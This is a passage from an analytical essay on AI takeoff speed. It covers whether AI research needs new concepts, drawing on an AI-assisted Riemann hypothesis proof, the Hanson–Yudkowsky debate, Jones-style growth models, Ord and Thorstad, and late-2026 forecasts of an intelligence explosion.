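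People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of an essential arithmetic bound. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

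### Theorems or understanding

For some mathematicians, Buzzard's remark shows that the most important work remains to be done. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from a line by the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis says his second-best result is a theorem in an unpublished paper on Garside theory, a branch of algebra, although its proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

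Bessis later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He regards the definitions as the better work, but says the profession gives "zero points" for definitions and gives its best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems. If a machine can prove hard theorems without making anything clearer, proving one is no longer a reliable sign of having formed a good concept.

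In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao similarly urged mathematicians to focus less on generating proofs and more on digesting them, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means solving the problems people have listed, with a "generative encounter" model, in which it is open-ended and depends on human purposes. All the main AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked, so they count as progress mainly on the checklist model.

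The opposite reading starts from what people expected. Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he's cracked a secret worth a million bucks* quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah as saying in 2018 that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis without "a totally new idea". In 2024 Quanta Magazine's *'Sensational' Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians had no idea how to prove it. Progress had come in small steps. In 1989 Brian Conrey proved that at least two fifths of the zeros lie on the critical line, and in 2026 an internal version of Claude raised that bound above two thirds. Lamzouri presented the result in a talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

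*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky adds that people could have suspected that the famous problems AI had solved earlier just happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named its proof in advance as a warning sign. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to "Move 37", a 2016 move by AlphaGo that professional Go players found baffling and later admired.

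Both readings can be right, since one is about what the proof has given people and the other is about what machines can do. The result is a problem for the cultural-accumulation argument whether or not the proof needed a new concept. If it didn't, experts had mistaken a shortage of skill for a shortage of ideas, and they might make the same mistake about AI research, which weakens premise 4. If it did, a mathematician and a machine found the concept and made it work within months, which counts against premise 3, at least in mathematics.

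A critic can answer that the new concept was small, that Alpöge supplied its first version, and that thousands of earlier mathematicians supplied the mathematics around it. The critic can add that Lean checked whether each of the pair's steps was valid, whereas no program can check whether a definition is worth making. The only test of a definition's worth is whether others use it, which has usually taken years. Bessis posted his definitions in 2006, and the 700-page book on Garside theory that used them appeared in 2015. Axiom Math and Liu took nine days to build on the chain of theta lifts, though they already knew from a famous theorem that it was worth the effort.

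## What the argument implies for takeoff speed

The critics' claim that new concepts come slowly, even to machines, implies a slow takeoff only if self-improvement needs such concepts, as premise 4 says it does. Well before language models existed, people were arguing about whether it does.

### Small insights and large ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

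Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

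Hanson thought the same was true of minds. After Eurisko, Douglas Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. If what a system knows matters more than its basic design, then a clever redesign is less likely to set off an explosion. In 2010 he also compared minds to cities, arguing that nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep principle that makes a new city vastly better than New York, because a city works well when many details are right.

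Yudkowsky gave more weight to large insights, meaning knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He thought Cyc had almost no real knowledge, because if you replaced every English word in it with a random symbol, it could do little more than count and check simple logic, whereas the chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. Hanson answered that scrambling every word a person hears and speaks would also ruin their conversation.

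Yudkowsky already relied mainly on the argument about reinvestment, that an AI could redesign itself as human brains never could. He expected this self-redesign either to peter out, as Eurisko did, or to explode. Progress at a familiar human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely.

Neither Hanson's view nor Yudkowsky's supports the whole cultural-accumulation argument. If Hanson is right, improvement consists mostly of small steps, few of which need a new concept. The community that takes those steps could also be made up of machines. If Yudkowsky is right, self-improvement does need new ideas, but a better mind can find them on its own.

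Language models have since partly vindicated both men. They depend on enormous amounts of content, as Hanson and Lenat expected, but they learned it from text rather than from a list of facts entered by hand. Making that learning work at scale required new designs such as the transformer.

### Where recent progress came from

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of the last decade into three factors. Each year, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together they give

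1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

On a logarithmic scale, better chips and more money account for about 55% of this growth. Better algorithms account for the other 45%, mostly through small changes. Some newer estimates put algorithmic gains at sixfold a year, which would raise their share to about 58%.

This accounting may understate the value of new concepts. Companies spent more on hardware partly because the transformer made the spending worthwhile, so some of that idea's effect is counted as an effect of spending. The figures show that most yearly gains did not need a breakthrough of their own, but they can't show how long gains would have continued without any breakthroughs.

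Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas more directly. In TasteVal, their test of how well AI chooses experiments, they sorted 540 of the models' final solutions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a part that was not in the literature. None of the 540 was invented. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, found no inventions either.

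The human experts invented nothing in this sense. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Among the models, composed solutions were the most common kind in every group of runs that reached at least half the experts' efficiency. For research on this scale, premise 4 is false, because both people and machines made progress by recombining what they knew. But each attempt had only 40 hours on one processor, and another AI classified the solutions. An idea as big as the transformer might appear once in several years of work by a whole field, so one would probably not appear in a test this short.

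### A growth model

Economists have a standard model for asking whether research will speed up or slow down. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology and *S* the amount of research effort. The yearly increase in *A* is then proportional to

*S*^λ × *A*^φ

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent φ describes how earlier ideas affect later ones. It is positive if earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if they make them harder to find because the easy discoveries have been used up. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain each year.

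The picture changes if AI does the research. Suppose *A* measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Twice the efficiency means that the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. The yearly increase in *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ + φ). Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to

*A*^(λ + φ − 1)

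If λ + φ is more than 1, growth accelerates as *A* rises. If it is less than 1, growth slows down.

Take λ = 0.6, and suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes a year. With φ = 0.5, the exponents add up to 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With φ = 0.3, they add up to 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7% longer. The time needed for larger gains is:

| Gain in *A* | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.3 |
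|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 year | 1 year |
| About a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| About a millionfold | 11 years | 42 years |
| About a billionfold | 13 years | 98 years |
| Infinite | 15 years | never |

The two cases eventually differ enormously, but nobody could tell them apart early on in real data, since the second doubling takes about eleven months in one and thirteen in the other. The table also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode. When λ + φ is slightly above or below 1, growth can continue for many years at a pace that people could follow.

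Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not intelligence. A thousandfold gain in *A* means a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. He suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. But the result also depends on better AI producing more useful research, and Liu and colleagues warn that an agent can become more capable without getting better at producing further improvements.

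### What slow concepts would do to the curve

This model could represent the cultural-accumulation argument as a lower φ, an input that AI cannot supply, or a series of rare steps that must happen before any further growth.

If each useful concept is harder to reach than the last, φ is lower. With λ = 0.6, growth stops accelerating once φ falls below 0.4, and progress continues but keeps slowing. The history of concepts doesn't clearly point to a low φ, though. Angular momentum depended on momentum, and Leibniz's calculus depended on the algebra of curves. When critics say that concepts build on one another, they mean that earlier ideas help later ones, which raises φ. To argue for a low φ, they need evidence that good ideas are running out.

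Research might need an input that AI cannot supply, such as human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, or time in a laboratory. Suppose AI supplies a share *a* of the research effort, people supply the rest, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In the simplest version of this model, growth accelerates only if *a*λ + φ is more than 1. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, *a* has to be above 83%. If nothing can replace the missing input, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. *A* then grows only as the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

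The missing input could also be the ability to divide up work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares the effects of coordination methods improving at different rates. If coordination methods keep up with the number of artificial researchers, they don't slow the explosion. If they fall behind the researchers but still improve faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Variety among researchers also matters. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and copies of today's models think more alike than people do.

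*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between fields to the model. Advances in one field help research in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

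A critic who relies on an input that AI cannot supply therefore has to show that AI will remain unable to supply it. A task that AI takes over after three years would delay an explosion but not prevent one. The simulation also has a weakness, since trends in AI reflect the new concepts the field has found. Projecting those trends forward assumes that the same effort will keep producing new concepts at a similar rate.

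**Rare steps.** The smooth curve could also be an average over long pauses. Ord lists several ceilings at which an explosion might stall, and one is the limit of the current type of algorithm. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what a different approach could do with the same chips. In the simplest model of a ceiling, the yearly increase in *A* is

*kA* − *kA*²/*K*

While *A* is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As *A* approaches the ceiling *K*, growth slows to a stop. A new concept would raise *K* and start another burst of growth.

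Suppose that each new concept allows a thousandfold gain, which AI achieves in one year, and that finding the next concept takes ten years. *A* then rises a thousandfold every eleven years, doubling every 13 months on average. This is close to the starting pace in the table above, so growth would not accelerate over several decades. But *A* would double ten times during each one-year burst, and a single burst that began near human level might transform the world. If AI could also find the next concept in one year, a thousandfold gain would take two years. Premise 3 concerns whether the time needed to find new concepts shrinks as AI improves.

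### How short can a generation be?

Ord's own contribution concerns the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. The equations above treat improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in steps, and only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date unless they become shorter and shorter. Ord proves that *A* can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, while the gains add up without limit. Larger gains in each generation cannot make up for generation times that stay long.

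In Chalmers's series of machines, each is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, so intelligence grows without limit within four years. Suppose instead that no generation can take less than a month. The first five take 46.5 months in all, and after that a new one arrives every month. Twelve gains of 10% multiply intelligence by about 3.1 each year. That is still very fast, but the growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. If every generation needed a year-long experiment, intelligence would grow by only 10% a year.

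Some ways of improving AI are much quicker than others. According to Ord, it takes seconds to design a better scaffold (the software that organises a model's work), months to design a better initial training process, and decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Redesigning scaffolds alone would probably soon stop producing improvements. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, settle into a fast exponential, and eventually level off.

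The argument does not imply that self-improvement would be slow or safe. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Thorstad's broader case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His reasons have little to do with culture. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, any single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and chips are approaching physical limits. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

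He compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because the easy ideas would still be gone. The drug figures support a low φ better than the long history of number does, because they show returns falling as a field advances.

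How far returns fall matters more than the fact that they fall, however. Thorstad's main example is the 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips, from 1971 to 2014. Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. In the growth model, a steady percentage rate requires *S*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^(1 − φ). With λ = 0.6,

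18^0.6 ≈ 5.7 ≈ 3,000,000^0.116

This gives a φ of about 0.88, well above the 0.4 at which growth starts to accelerate. If chips had been able to do the research, they would have improved faster than the research got harder. But they could not have built the factories, and as Thorstad would rightly point out, a rate measured over 43 years may not last.

Thorstad supports the claim about intelligence with evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Ord's discussion of measurement largely answers this evidence. Elo ratings, the usual scale for these games, are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so someone could equally say the programs improved exponentially. Thorstad's evidence from weather forecasting and protein folding doesn't depend on that scale.

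Thorstad's reply to Chalmers comes closest to the cultural argument. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed out that Alan Turing designed far more than an average person could. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. He also notes that Turing worked at the very start of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. Both points count against treating raw intelligence as the only input, but they don't show that a machine with Turing's skills and everything the field has learned since would run short of ideas.

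### Forecasts in late 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their results imply for the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research will speed up. If the recent improvement in models' skill at choosing experiments continues and carries over to leading laboratories, the probability that better research judgement alone would be enough for an explosion rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The model ties research judgement to general capability, so the calculation in effect assumes that any new ideas AI research needs will come as models become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress may slow if the trend comes to depend on novel ideas.

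*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested a different kind of judgement and found AI much weaker. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the earlier work that people built on, and 18% at matching their ideas. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than its concrete approaches. But the study measures agreement with human choices, so an agent would score badly whether its idea was useless or better than anyone's in the field.

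The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This is evidence about research as people do it now, which is a mixture of small changes and occasional new ideas. A forecast of a year or two can be right even if new concepts arrive slowly, provided that existing concepts are enough to build AI that can do the whole job.

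The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts don't depend on any particular view of concepts, because a shortage of new ideas could cause such a delay, but so could a shortage of chips for experiments or the difficulty of automating physical work.

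The forecasts would be easier to compare if they separately estimated how many new concepts are needed and how long each will take. Someone who thinks AI still needs two or three ideas as important as the transformer, and that each will take five years even with AI's help, should add ten or fifteen years to a forecast based on current trends. The forecast would barely change if they expected AI to find each idea within months.

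### Recombination, cheap tests and slow experiments

If AI can only recombine existing concepts, takeoff could still be fast, but it would level off at the limit of what those concepts allow. That limit may be high, since small changes have brought most of the last decade's gains in algorithms. AI could then be better than people at most existing kinds of work but still depend on them for its next basic idea. That idea might take years to arrive, or the AI might not need one.

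If AI can also form concepts wherever results are easy to verify, it would progress quickly in mathematics, programming and games, and more slowly in fields where only experience or argument can show that an idea is good. Ord similarly argues that much recent progress has come from training models with rewards for answers that a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. In that case, even unlimited computing power might not produce a system more capable than people at everything.

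AI research lies partly on each side of this line. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear score matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. The human experts had been able to see their scores, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. If the effect is real, lacking a clear score roughly halves the models' efficiency, which at the recent rate of improvement would set them back by three or four months. But in these tasks a good answer still existed and the models only had to guess how the researchers would score it, whereas someone who proposes a new aim for a whole field has no existing answer or scoring method to guess.

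If AI must wait for physical experiments, the pace of progress depends on how many it needs and how many it can run at once. Software could still improve a great deal on existing chips while people built new factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating. It gives a 65% chance for the feedback from better chip technology and 80% for that from producing more chips. The more physical routes are thus more likely to keep progress accelerating, but each cycle takes longer because someone has to test new materials and build new machines. So AI might advance very quickly for a year or two, then slow to the pace of construction until the next generation of chips was ready.
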